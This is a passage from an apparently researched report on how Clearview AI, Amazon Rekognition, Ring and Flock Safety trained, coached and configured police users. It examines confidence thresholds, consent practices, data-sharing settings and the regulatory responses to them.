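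The difference between the two forces suggests that the emails alone didn't make officers search heavily. New York's detectives were already keen, and some wrote to the company themselves. The free trials mattered in both places because they let officers act on whatever interest they had without asking anyone.

### Clearview's replies and later controls

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, responded to the Green Bay emails by citing the tool that let administrators monitor searches and revoke accounts. In March 2020 the company's lawyer, Ekeland (2020), told Senator Edward Markey that a small startup "cannot effectively act as a civil rights and internal affairs oversight body" for American police. The company therefore asked each organisation to appoint an administrator. Ekeland also wrote that Clearview knew of no abuse of its software and that it trained users through demonstrations,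 video calls and written materials.

Clearview chose to give accounts to individual officers whose employers might not know about them. This made it harder for the employers to supervise the officers, and a startup can't supervise thousands of officers itself. Because employers might not have known about the accounts, the absence of reported abuse is weak evidence that there was none.

In June, Ekeland (2020) told a House committee that departments' own training staff taught officers to check matches by eye. A police captain in Senoia, Georgia, who had moved from a free trial to a paid licence, had told BuzzFeed News that he hadn't needed any training to get or use the app. When the committee asked how many users Clearview had suspended for breaking its code of conduct, Ekeland replied that the company took enforcement seriously but that information about specific users was confidential.

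Clearview did add controls. After March 2020, trial users needed a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor them. *Cops Are Using Facial Recognition Technology More Than Previously Revealed* (Tuccille, 2021) quotes a sign-up form on which applicants stated that their supervisor had authorised the request, so on that form, at least, approval rested on the applicant's word. In autumn 2020 the company added features that made searches easier to audit. By October, version 2 of Clearview AI's *Code of Conduct* required an administrator, which the company had previously requested, and banned personal use. By March 2021 Clearview stated on its website that officers had to enter a case number before searching.

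Requiring a case number makes a casual search of a friend more awkward and gives an auditor something to check. The other controls depended on a department knowing its officers were using Clearview. Tacoma's year-long trial continued for about eight months after Clearview began requiring approval and an administrator.

### What regulators decided about the trials

In October 2019 police from 21 countries met at Europol, the European Union's police agency, to identify victims of child abuse. Some participants, who were not Europol staff, presented Clearview to the others. Officers from several countries then tried it after returning home. Sweden's police authority said a few of its employees had used the tool briefly without its knowledge or approval. The country's data protection regulator still fined the authority $290,000 in February 2021.

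Managers at Finland's National Bureau of Investigation also learned from BuzzFeed News that their officers had run nearly 120 searches. They reported a possible data breach to the national data protection ombudsman, who began an investigation. The European Data Protection Board had advised in June 2020 that police use of such a service would probably conflict with EU law. That law allows police to use biometric data only when necessary, and a force can hardly judge whether a search is necessary if it doesn't know about it.

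Canada's privacy commissioner ruled in 2021 that the RCMP had broken privacy law by using Clearview. The RCMP, which disputed the ruling, was a paying customer, so its problem went beyond unapproved trials. The force had said it used the app in 15 child exploitation cases and that this helped rescue two children. Such benefits explain much of the app's appeal to officers, but a department could also get them through approved accounts.

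In 2021 Utah's legislature passed a bill that bans state agencies from accepting free face recognition trials. Officers must also submit a written request before each search and may search only in felony cases or when someone's life is at risk.

### Access and training in 2026

Some of the organisations whose staff used free trials now use Clearview officially. Employees of US Customs and Border Protection had run nearly 7,500 searches by early 2020, when the agency had no contract with the company. The agency now uses the app to support its intelligence and vetting work, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*.

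City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) shows the current process for a paying department. The Florida city planned to renew its police department's subscription for $11,400 in the first year and $28,500 in the second. The order form names a police commander as the administrator, and whoever signs it must confirm that the department has completed its purchasing procedures and approvals. The administrator must approve each user and monitor their searches, and a supervisor must authorise all use.

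Clearview's March 2026 terms require every user to complete training before getting access. Clearview teaches the technical side, and the department must provide any further training and policies needed to ensure that officers use the app lawfully and ethically. Braidwood proposed a similar division for Tasers, but he wanted the province, rather than each department, to write the policy.

Clearview still offers free trials. The training requirement also covers trial users, and the administrator is supposed to approve them, but someone whose employer hasn't signed anything can accept the terms by clicking a button. The leaked data ends in February 2020, so it can't show how well officers follow the newer rules.

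## Amazon Rekognition: a recommended threshold that police did not use

Clearview coached officers by email, but Amazon had little contact with the officers who used its face recognition service, Rekognition. Amazon launched Rekognition in late 2016 through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as a component that programmers build into their own software. The customer supplies the photos to search, decides what its staff see on screen, and sets how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. Amazon recommended a similarity threshold of 99% to police but left the default at 80%, and its best-known police customer used neither.

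### How a confidence threshold works

When someone submits a photo, Rekognition compares the face with those in the customer's collection and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. The results include only faces that score at or above a set minimum, called the *confidence threshold*. According to AWS's guide *Rekognition face matching*, the customer rather than the software decides whether two photos show the same person, using a threshold, human judgement or both.

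Suppose a detective has a picture of a shoplifter and searches the county jail's photos. The five most similar faces get these invented scores:

| Candidate | Score | Shown at 80% | Shown at 99% | Shown with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 81 | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | 67 | No | No | Yes |
| E | 52 | No | No | Yes |

At an 80% threshold, the detective sees three people. At 99% she sees nobody and has to find another lead. With no threshold she sees all five, and would see five faces even if the shoplifter had never been in the jail. The 99% threshold hides the right answer if A is the shoplifter, but it keeps five innocent people out of the investigation if none of them is.

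A score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the match is right. Route Fifty (2017) made this mistake when it reported that police could identify suspects with "no less than 80 percent accuracy". The chance of a false match also depends on how many photos are searched. AWS cites a laboratory test that used clear, well-lit photos and a threshold of 95. Even in the demographic group with the most false matches, the software wrongly matched only about 1.2 of every million pairs of different people. But a search of 300,000 photos involves 300,000 comparisons, so that rate would produce about one false match for every three searches. Security footage is rarely as clear as the photos in the test.

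### The ACLU's test of the default

In July 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the group built a collection of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of Congress. In the test, which cost $12.33, the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members.

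Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Twenty-eight matches are too few to measure that gap precisely, but earlier research had also found face recognition less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that an 80% confidence threshold was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. In a blog post that week, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the company said that it still recommended at least 99% for police and that they should treat a match as only one input among others.

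Amazon's objection was reasonable, because the ACLU didn't show how many false matches would remain at 99%. But the test did show what customers get with the default settings, which many users of such software keep. Snow answered that Amazon made no effort to ask customers what they were using Rekognition for. He also pointed out that Amazon's website recommended 80% for recognising human faces at the time.

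### What deputies in Washington County saw

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was the first US police agency known to use Rekognition. Chris Adzima, an analyst there, loaded about 300,000 jail photos and had a system running in less than three weeks. It cost about $700 to set up and $7 a month to run.

In early 2019 a spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." That spring, reporters from the Washington Post, owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, spent two days with the deputies. They reported that deputies got five faces for every search, however weak the matches, and saw no scores (republished in the Daily Herald as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*). Adzima had removed the scores himself. He chose to return five results every time because deputies who got none wondered whether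 they had done something wrong. He also added a purple "scanning" animation, inspired by television police shows.

The office must have set its own threshold to get this result, because Amazon applies a default of 80% when a search doesn't specify one. Adzima had presumably set it close to zero. In sample code he published for the office's mobile app, the threshold is 0.85. Amazon's scale runs from 0 to 100, so that setting would exclude almost nobody, though some readers took it to mean 85%.

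Amazon provided documentation and technical support but didn't train the investigators directly. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County wrote that the documentation was "very lacking or wrong". The sheriff's office trained its deputies by emailing them its policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed that a search for O.J. Simpson had returned a bearded white man, to remind them that people still had to interpret the results. The warning was good, but without scores deputies couldn't tell a close match from a weak one.

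More than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in 2018, mostly for minor crimes, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. One search, over a stolen $11.99 tank of welding gas, led to an arrest three months later. The sheriff's office credited the software with dozens of arrests. A public records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned it, because deputies didn't have to record using it.

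Deputies could also search with artists' sketches of suspects, which AI experts thought more likely to produce false matches. Amazon said this didn't break its rules, and later called it an experiment that was not part of the current system. The company said it expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches", but the deputies' screens didn't show it.

### What Amazon knew and promoted

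Amazon had known about the Oregon system since at least 15 June 2017, when it published a guest post by Adzima on its AI blog (date given in a records request by the ACLU, 2018). *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017) explained how to build the system and included code for other programmers to copy. The code for the web version requested the five best results and didn't specify a threshold.

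Adzima also described a test in which a detective sent 20 photos of people whose identities the analysts didn't know. The team ran each photo and picked the face that looked most similar. They were right for 15 of the 20, or 75%. Adzima presented this as a success, but people reviewing the results by eye had failed to identify the other five.

In his first example from real police work, a man had walked out of a hardware store without paying. The search returned four candidates with scores above 80%, and one looked familiar to the team. A detective found the man's Facebook page, where he was wearing the same hoodie as the thief. A 99% threshold might well have left him out of the results. In another example, the picture was so poor that it was hard to identify the person by eye. AWS's guide now rules out images too blurry for a human to recognise the face.

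Adzima said Amazon's account executives were surprised and excited that he was using the service for police work. "You're AWS-famous now," one wrote to him in 2017. The executive wanted to introduce him to someone at a body camera company who was interested in how he "overcame stakeholder resistance".

Adzima recalled that Amazon "didn't really have a firm idea" of real-world uses. Adzima, a customer, worked out how police could use the product, and Amazon then advertised his method to others. A programmer in another department who followed the post would have learned how to build a police search tool, but not that police should set the threshold to 99%.

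### How good is the sheriff's defence?

The sheriff's office said that it had treated the results as leads, never as matches. Its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action based solely on a lead. The policy also required a link to a crime and banned mass surveillance, with some exceptions.

This is a reasonable argument against a 99% threshold. One of the office's slides shows a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which the threshold would have hidden. A list of five faces may also be less misleading than a single face marked 99%, since an investigator can see that most of the five must be wrong. Deputies had no threshold before Rekognition either, when they faxed pictures around the office and hoped someone would recognise the suspect.

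But the defence doesn't explain why deputies couldn't see the scores. Rekognition returns a score with every candidate, so the office could have shown all five faces and told deputies whether the best one had scored 97 or 40.

The ban on acting on a lead alone also depends on what counts as further evidence. The hoodie was good evidence because the software hadn't chosen the man for his clothes. The detective's team also noted "many facial similarities" in the Facebook picture, but this added much less, because the software had picked him for looking like the thief. Checking by eye is also limited by people's skill at comparing strangers' faces. Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, worried that investigators would stop asking who committed the crime and start looking for evidence to support the computer's answer. Deputies also sometimes used the results to visit a suspect's home, which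 might not count as enforcement action.

The office's staff sometimes described the tool more confidently. Adzima told SiliconANGLE (2018) that he could identify people "with a high level of certainty" if they had been in the county's jail.

Deputies and public defenders agreed that nobody had yet challenged an arrest by arguing that the photo match was mistaken. But one detective said, "We want them to keep guessing," and defendants could not always find out about the search, so the lack of challenges is less reassuring.

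### Amazon's changing advice

*About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), includes a timeline of Amazon's statements. It starts with the 2017 guest post, where POGO reads the threshold as 85%, and then lists the July 2018 recommendations of 95% and 99%. In January 2019 Amazon repeated the 99% figure when it criticised an MIT study, which had found that Rekognition made more errors when classifying women and people with darker skin.

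Days later, news broke that the sheriff's office used no threshold. Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, defended the office on Twitter, saying its investigations were "100% human driven". An AWS spokesman wrote approvingly that the police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Soon afterwards, Amazon published guidelines in which it told police to always use a 99% threshold for identification, or whenever civil liberties could be at risk.

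In July 2018, Amazon asked police to use both a 99% threshold and human review. It therefore could not consistently recommend 99% only for automated decisions and a lower threshold when a person reviews every result. Its documentation allowed lower thresholds for some purposes, such as finding missing people, but the sheriff's office searched for suspects in cases from theft to homicide.

Amazon could suspend customers for irresponsible use, but it also told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% advice did not count as irresponsible. The company declined to say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used. It probably could have, since the customer's software sends any threshold it has set to Amazon as part of the search request.

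POGO also accuses Amazon of privately encouraging police to use lower thresholds and of helping to design the Oregon system. Adzima says he made the main design choices himself. The evidence for Amazon's public praise is much stronger. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, the company said it was proud to work with the sheriff's office and that the public had never complained about the system.

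### The moratorium

In June 2020, during widespread protests over police violence, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition for a year, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2020) that this was "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and predicted that Amazon would lobby for industry-friendly regulation. In May 2021, Amazon extended the ban "until further notice", according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*.

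AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, still include the ban. Congress is still debating the issue. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems.

The moratorium is firmer than the 99% advice, but narrow. It bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. In the same terms, Amazon tells law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to describe that use publicly, so it evidently expects some of this use to continue. When the Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation.

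The ban doesn't mention armed forces either. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photos of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition (summarised in Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). The leaked documents don't show what thresholds or human review the military applied (Bureau of AI, *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*). AWS said it could not see its customers' workloads. If so, it would struggle to notice a police department breaking the ban. A former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police despite the ban, and Amazon denies the allegation (Biometric Update, *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*).

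Amazon's sales staff still work with the police. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes emails in which an AWS team promoted other companies' products, including Veritone's face-tracking software, to departments.

Rekognition remains largely self-service. In an offer to British public bodies, AWS (2026) describes how customers create an account, set permissions and follow tutorials with sample code. For photo searches, the threshold is still optional, can be set anywhere from 0 to 100% and defaults to 80%, according to AWS's documentation. For searches of live video, Amazon enforces a minimum of 80% and raises any lower threshold to that level, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*.

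## Ring: support staff who coached police

Amazon had little contact with the officers who used Rekognition, but staff at Ring, the doorbell camera company it bought in 2018, emailed officers regularly. Ring's main customers are householders, who can choose whether to share their footage with the police. In the emails that reporters obtained, Ring's staff taught police how to get more householders to agree, rather than telling them to get around this choice.

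### How police asked for footage

A Ring camera can record whenever it detects movement, and owners who pay for storage can keep the videos for up to 60 days. Ring also runs Neighbors, a free app where people post about local crime. From 2018, Ring gave police their own version, the Neighbors Portal, which included a tool for requesting video.

An officer chose an area and a time range and wrote the request, which Ring emailed to owners there who had video from that time. Ring said owners could share everything, pick certain videos, opt out of all future requests, or decline by doing nothing. In the email, Ring told them that sharing "is absolutely your choice", according to Gizmodo. Police couldn't see who had received the email.

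Ring put the same rule in its agreements with police. In one agreement, released by the Village of Bensenville (2019) in Illinois, Ring promised not to give the police department any footage without the owner's consent or "properly issued legal process", such as a warrant. The department agreed to use the portal only for genuine police work.

### The Bloomfield and Maywood emails

In 2019 reporters used public records requests to get Ring's correspondence with police in Bloomfield, New Jersey. Marshall and Matsakis' *Amazon/Ring Records from Bloomfield* (2019) shows that the township rejected one request as too vague and released 93 pages only after the reporters had named seven officers. Vice reported on the released emails and on others from nearby Maywood.

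On 1 May a Ring representative emailed three Bloomfield officers to ask whether they needed help with the portal, and told them to "keep up the great job commenting and posting!" In another email, a representative praised the department's posts on Neighbors and said that talking to residents there would be "critical in increasing the opt-in rate", meaning the share of owners who agree to hand over video.

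At the end of May, the commander of Bloomfield's detective bureau wrote that his requests for videos were getting no responses. The only video he had received came from someone his officers had asked in person. He asked whether there was anything they could "blast out" to encourage owners to share. The representative replied that the departments with the best opt-in rates were active on social media, sent speakers to community meetings and spread the news by word of mouth.

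In Maywood, a "Partner Success Associate", Ring's title for its customer success staff, told an officer to accompany every video request with a public post on Neighbors, and supplied a sample post. An associate also congratulated Maywood police on sending out a request so quickly, calling it "awesome!!" Ring provided templates for the video requests.

Much of this is ordinary advice about community relations. Chris Gilliard, a professor, told Vice that community activists would recommend some of it too, but he objected to police building relationships with the community through Amazon.

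The exchange with the detective is more troubling. Under Ring's own rules, an owner who did not respond had declined. But when owners ignored the detective, he treated their silence as a publicity problem, and Ring's representative helped him work on it.

### What a new department learned

The Bensenville records show how a police department learned to use the portal. In May 2019, an officer who owned a Ring doorbell contacted the company after struggling to find homes with cameras near a burglary. The police chief thought the agreement looked "pretty standard", and the village manager replied that a lawyer didn't need to review it.

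The portal opened on 2 July, even though Ring's trainer had cancelled the officer's final session. Six days later the chief emailed all his officers a picture from a portal report of "suspicious circumstances" and asked whether anyone recognised the person. Ring didn't train the wider group until 15 July.

In his follow-up email, the trainer advised officers to comment on every post by a resident and to publish a post whenever they sent a video request. He linked to Ring's guidelines for police but didn't mention that owners could refuse a request, though he may have said so in the session. He had also told the department not to show the public "the video request process itself", because it often contained sensitive investigative information. The next day Ring asked the chief how likely he was to recommend the portal to others in law enforcement.

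### What the coaching did to consent

The consent rule requires the owner's agreement but doesn't cover how police may seek it, so all the advice in the emails was compatible with the rule. Still, the advice changed what police and Ring used consent for. Consent was supposed to let owners control their footage, and Ring's staff turned it into a rate that a department could improve. They were also helping police persuade Ring's own customers, who probably didn't know this when they opened a request.

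It's less clear that owners felt pressured. Friedman, Heydari and colleagues audited the portal on behalf of New York University's Policing Project and published the results in *Ring Neighbors & NPSS* in December 2021. They found no evidence that the requests were coercive, and suspected that an email is much less intimidating than an officer at the door. Ring had asked for the audit and offered $25,000 towards its cost, and the auditors gave the money to charity.

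The law professor Andrew Ferguson was more worried, saying that people find it hard to refuse the police, especially if they are young, live alone or belong to a minority. One police captain said his officers knocked on doors when owners didn't respond online, so an owner who ignored an email might still have to refuse in person.

Consent also protected only the owner. Neighbours and passers-by who appeared in the video had no say.

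### Free cameras and discounts

Ring rewarded departments for promoting its products. Vice's *‘FUCK CRIME’* drew on records from more than 90 cities that had partnered with the company. Ring gave departments up to 40 free cameras to raffle or give away, and more when residents downloaded the Neighbors app through the department's link. A representative told police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, "App downloads at 273!" and said they were in second place nationally. Some agreements required police to encourage people to adopt Ring's cameras.

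When police in Chandler, Arizona, asked three of Ring's rivals for a grant or discount code, one offered 15% off and the others didn't reply. Ring offered 25 free cameras, and Chandler became a Ring partner.

Individual officers benefited too. Bensenville's agreement ruled out compensation between the department and the company, but the trainer's email included a code for $50 off Ring devices. In Los Angeles, Ring offered officers rewards based on how many people bought products with the officers' personal discount codes, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. A Ring spokesperson said the campaign had ended "years ago", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

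Discounts gave police a reason to recommend Ring, but owners could still refuse requests for footage. Friedman and colleagues cite reports that police agencies took away that choice by helping residents buy Ring cameras on condition that they hand over any footage the police requested. Those owners had agreed before they knew what the police would want. Ring didn't run these schemes, and the auditors thought that only regulation could prevent them.

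### How often owners shared video

Nobody has published the share of owners who agreed, and Ring didn't let the auditors publish the number of videos owners shared. The auditors reported that police sent more than 20,000 requests in 2021, up to about the start of December, and downloaded less than 100 hours of video. Assuming 45 seconds per clip, they estimated that this was fewer than 8,000 clips. On that estimate, at least three in five requests led to no download. Police could watch videos without downloading them, so some of those requests may still have helped.

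The auditors also read several thousand requests. The most common subjects were thefts from vehicles (25%) and shootings (16%). In February 2019 a Ring spokesperson had told The Intercept (2019) that requests must include a case or incident number. But about 15% of the requests the auditors read didn't state the type of crime, and a smaller number asked for footage of suspicious activity without mentioning an incident. Ring enforced the rule at least once, rejecting a request that had no case number.

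### Ring's reply, and footage released without consent

Ring responded to the Vice story by saying it would not release customers' information to the government without a "valid and binding legal demand". It told Engadget that police had no access to individual cameras and got footage through the portal only if the owner agreed (*Amazon is reportedly teaching police how to get Ring footage*, 2019). Ring restated the consent rule in these answers but didn't address the advice on how to get more people to consent.

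Some police had misunderstood the rule. A spokesman for the sheriff in Fresno County, California, had said Ring could legally send police a video from its servers if they asked within 60 days of the recording. Techdirt's *Ring Is Teaching Cops How To Obtain Doorbell Camera Footage* reports that the news site GovTech presented this as a way to get footage an owner had refused to share. Ring disputed the spokesman's account and said it was working with the sheriff's office to correct it.

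Ring releases some footage without the owner's consent. It received about 1,600 search warrants in 2020, up from 536 in 2019, and complied fully with about half. It also releases footage in emergencies, an exception the Bensenville agreement didn't mention. Hadero (2022), in *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent*, reported that Ring had done this 11 times so far that year. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that in each case Ring had decided in good faith that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Ring bases these decisions on what the police tell it, so the owner and a judge may have no chance to object beforehand.

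### From private emails to public posts

Ring made more than 100 changes during the audit. It dropped the old agreements and their secrecy clauses, promised to publish its training materials and stopped donating cameras to police. It also stopped actively recruiting police departments, but the number of partners still grew from about 2,000 in late 2021 to more than 2,600 by 2023, according to The Markup (2023).

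Ring made its main change to the product in 2021, when it replaced the emailed requests with public posts on Neighbors. Anyone using the app nearby could see what the police were asking for, and Ring kept the full text of every request on the department's public profile. Ring's staff checked each post before it appeared and rejected those that didn't identify the type of incident.

The number of requests and the number of people who saw them stayed about level, but owners shared fewer videos and police downloaded fewer. Police kept a larger share of the videos they received. Owners may have shared less because people are more likely to respond to an email addressed to them than to a post in a feed. Ring had also tightened its rules on what a request must contain, so the new format may not account for the whole drop. The auditors relied on Ring for these trends and gave no figures.

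### The tool's end and its return through Axon

On 24 January 2024, Ring announced that it was removing the request tool, according to SafeWise's *Ring Puts an End to Police Access to Doorbell Cam Footage*. Police who wanted video could still ask owners in person or get a warrant.

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, rejoined the company in 2025 and reversed the decision, citing Ring's "enormous impact" on neighbourhood safety (WBUR, 2025). The new tool, Community Requests, runs through Axon, the maker of the Taser. According to PhoneArena, a local agency verified with Axon's evidence system submits a place, a time range and details of the investigation, and the request then appears publicly on Neighbors. Police still can't see who ignored it, and federal agencies can't use the tool. Ring says owners also get requests by email unless they turn this off in the app's settings.

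The connection to Axon may affect how long police keep the footage. Under the old tool, Ring deleted a video from the department's account after 30 days unless an officer had downloaded it. The auditors had suggested linking the portal to an evidence system, which would record who had handled each video, but they warned that police might store footage in such systems for months or years.

In October 2025 Ring announced a second route for requests, through Flock Safety, which sells licence plate cameras to police. Ring cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026, days after its Super Bowl advertisement about finding a lost dog with Ring cameras caused a public outcry. Ring (2026) said the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected, and that it had never sent Flock any customer videos. *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* (Janjevic, 2026) identified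 the advertisement as the trigger, which the timing makes likely, though both companies described the cancellation as a joint decision.

Community Requests continued through Axon. Ring defended it by citing a December 2025 shooting near Brown University, after which seven residents shared 168 videos. Ring said one of the videos led police to a key witness and helped solve the case, according to Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026).

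### Did the product matter more than the policy?

Throughout these years, Ring told owners that sharing was voluntary. Police practice changed mostly when Ring changed the tool. Owners shared less after Ring replaced the emails with posts, and when Ring removed the tool in 2024, police could no longer use the app to send a request to every owner in an area. There are no good figures on whether police then knocked on more doors or sought more warrants.

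Written rules also had an effect when somebody enforced them. After Ring began requiring more specific requests, it rejected more of them. It could do this because its staff read each request before publication. Ring had no similar review for a police department's subsidy scheme.

Ring's product changes were no more permanent than its policy changes, since it restored the request tool within two years of removing it. Its latest change may be harder for police to work around. In August 2026, Ring began introducing a new form of encryption as the default for users worldwide, which could limit what the company can give police, according to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026). Ring had offered end-to-end encryption for years, but owners had to turn it on themselves.

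## Flock Safety: sharing settings and search reasons

Flock Safety's cameras photograph every passing car and read its licence plate. Nobody asks the drivers for permission, whereas a Ring owner can refuse to hand over video. Flock operates more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to the ACLU (2026). Police departments rent them and decide which other agencies may search the results. Flock says these decisions belong entirely to its customers, but some customers have been surprised to learn how their accounts were set up.

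### Following one search

Suppose a police officer in Texas is looking for a stolen Honda. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) explains how the system works:

1. Flock's software has already turned each photo into text in a central database. It records the plate, make and colour, and even details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker.
2. The officer enters all or part of the plate and types a reason for the search.
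3. The query covers the cameras of the officer's own department and of every agency that shares data with it. An agency can share with nobody, with named agencies one at a time, with those inside a certain radius, with its whole state ("Statewide Lookup") or with the whole country ("National Lookup").
4. The software logs the user, department, date, plate, reason and any case number. It doesn't log what the search found.

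Each department can then read two monthly reports. The Organization Audit lists searches by its own officers, and the Network Audit lists outsiders' searches of its cameras.

A single query can cover thousands of agencies' networks. By October 2025, 75% of Flock's police customers had joined National Lookup, according to the company's answers to Senator Ron Wyden, reported in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025). A town that restricts the use of its cameras therefore depends on officers in other states to follow rules they have probably never read. Until late 2025, the town's main way of checking on those officers was to read whatever reason they had typed for a search.

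### Prohibited uses and actual searches

Flock hosts public "transparency portals" where departments post their rules and statistics. A demonstration page, Flock Safety's *Transparency Portal*, shows the company's stock wording. Its list of prohibited uses starts with immigration enforcement and also includes personal use and searches based solely on race, sex or religion. Flock's staff told departments they could edit or delete any field. A department that kept the stock wording would have announced a Flock-drafted ban on immigration searches.

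Officers made such searches anyway. In May 2025, records showed about 4,000 searches with reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration", according to Reason. Some Illinois officers said they had been doing informal favours for federal agents. In Virginia, outside agencies searched drivers' data more than 7 million times in a year. Reporters found that about 3,000 of these searches, fewer than one in 2,000, were related to immigration, but they could count only those whose stated reasons indicated this.

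Washington state law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found that at least eight agencies there had shared data directly with the US Border Patrol during 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. Its users gave reasons ranging from "narcotics trafficking" to "immigration" and "targeting". The researchers couldn't establish whether these departments had given the Border Patrol access by joining National Lookup, which requires ticking one box, or whether Flock had given it access another way.

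They dated the searches from at least 9 May to 24 August 2025. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) lists a pilot project with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, that ran between the same dates. In June, during the pilot, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said of data sharing: "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision."

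In August, Langley (2025) admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He disclosed the pilot and a similar one with Homeland Security Investigations, and said Flock had paused both. He also acknowledged that the company hadn't created separate permissions for federal users, and promised customers more training on sharing settings. Flock Safety (2025) still disputed the Washington findings, maintaining in *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* that it "never enrolls agencies in automatic data sharing". But a department can hardly decide whether to share with a federal agency if nobody has told it that the agency is on the network.

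### The abortion search

On 9 May 2025, a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched nationwide for a woman. The logged reason was "had an abortion, search for female". Texas bans almost all abortions, but the search included cameras in Yakima and Prosser, in Washington state, where abortion is legal.

The sheriff said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death. Flock Safety (2025) repeated his account and added that she was "never under criminal investigation" and that critics had misreported the case. The EFF then obtained the sheriff's records. Stanley recounts that the office had opened a "death investigation", asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and sent detectives to interview her and go through her text messages. Nobody charged her, and the records didn't mention any concern for her safety.

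The public learned of this search only because the user gave a candid reason. If the user had entered "missing person" or just "investigation", the search would have looked like thousands of others in Prosser's log. Officers elsewhere could conclude that less candid reasons attract less attention.

### Mountain View's cameras

Mountain View, California, had stricter rules than most cities. State law bans sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and the city also required its police chief or his designee to approve each California agency. The city says it worked closely with Flock at the start to build the system around these rules.

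Mountain View's first camera went live on 14 August 2024. National Lookup was on from then until some time in November, and the federal users who searched the camera's data included two offices of the firearms bureau and Langley Air Force Base. Statewide Lookup stayed on until 5 January 2026, when it covered 29 of the city's 30 cameras. Reporters found that more than 250 unapproved agencies had run roughly 600,000 searches in about a year (Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026)).

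Most of the officers behind that total probably had no particular interest in Mountain View, because a statewide query covers every participating agency at once. The logs don't show how many searches found a match, and the city blacked out the search reasons before releasing the logs. The police chief, Mike Canfield, said nothing had "jumped off the page" in an initial review.

The city's documents differ on who turned the settings on. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), issued on 30 January, says Flock turned on the nationwide setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. The Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026) quotes Canfield's report to the city council three weeks later. The report said an administrator could switch either lookup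 on or off with a "single click", and Flock couldn't establish who had changed the settings because it kept no log of such changes at the time. A Flock spokeswoman said the settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026).

Flock's staff could probably have changed the settings. In *The Platform*, van Pelt describes a tutorial video in which a Flock customer success manager opens the Olympia, Washington, police department's account. Her screen includes a button for ending Olympia's access to another department's cameras. In March 2025 Flock disabled National Lookup for every agency in California, so it can override a customer's sharing choice. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the Berkeley Police Accountability Board blames a contract clause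 that lets Flock upgrade its platform without the customer's consent. The clause may have allowed Flock to change the settings, but that doesn't prove it did so in Mountain View.

Canfield's stronger complaint is that nobody at Flock "discussed, demonstrated or presented" either lookup as something the department could configure, whether in the set-up calls, the tutorial or the meetings. If he is right, Flock failed to teach the department about the settings that determined whether it was obeying state law, even if one of his own officers clicked the button.

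The department also missed chances to catch the problem. It had mostly audited its own officers, and its occasional checks on outsiders found nothing. It found the open settings only in a deeper review, prompted partly by a records request the Voice filed in July 2025. Its process for approving partners was also imperfect. One approved partner was the El Cajon police department, and California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for sharing plate data with other states. Mountain View removed El Cajon after reporters asked about it.

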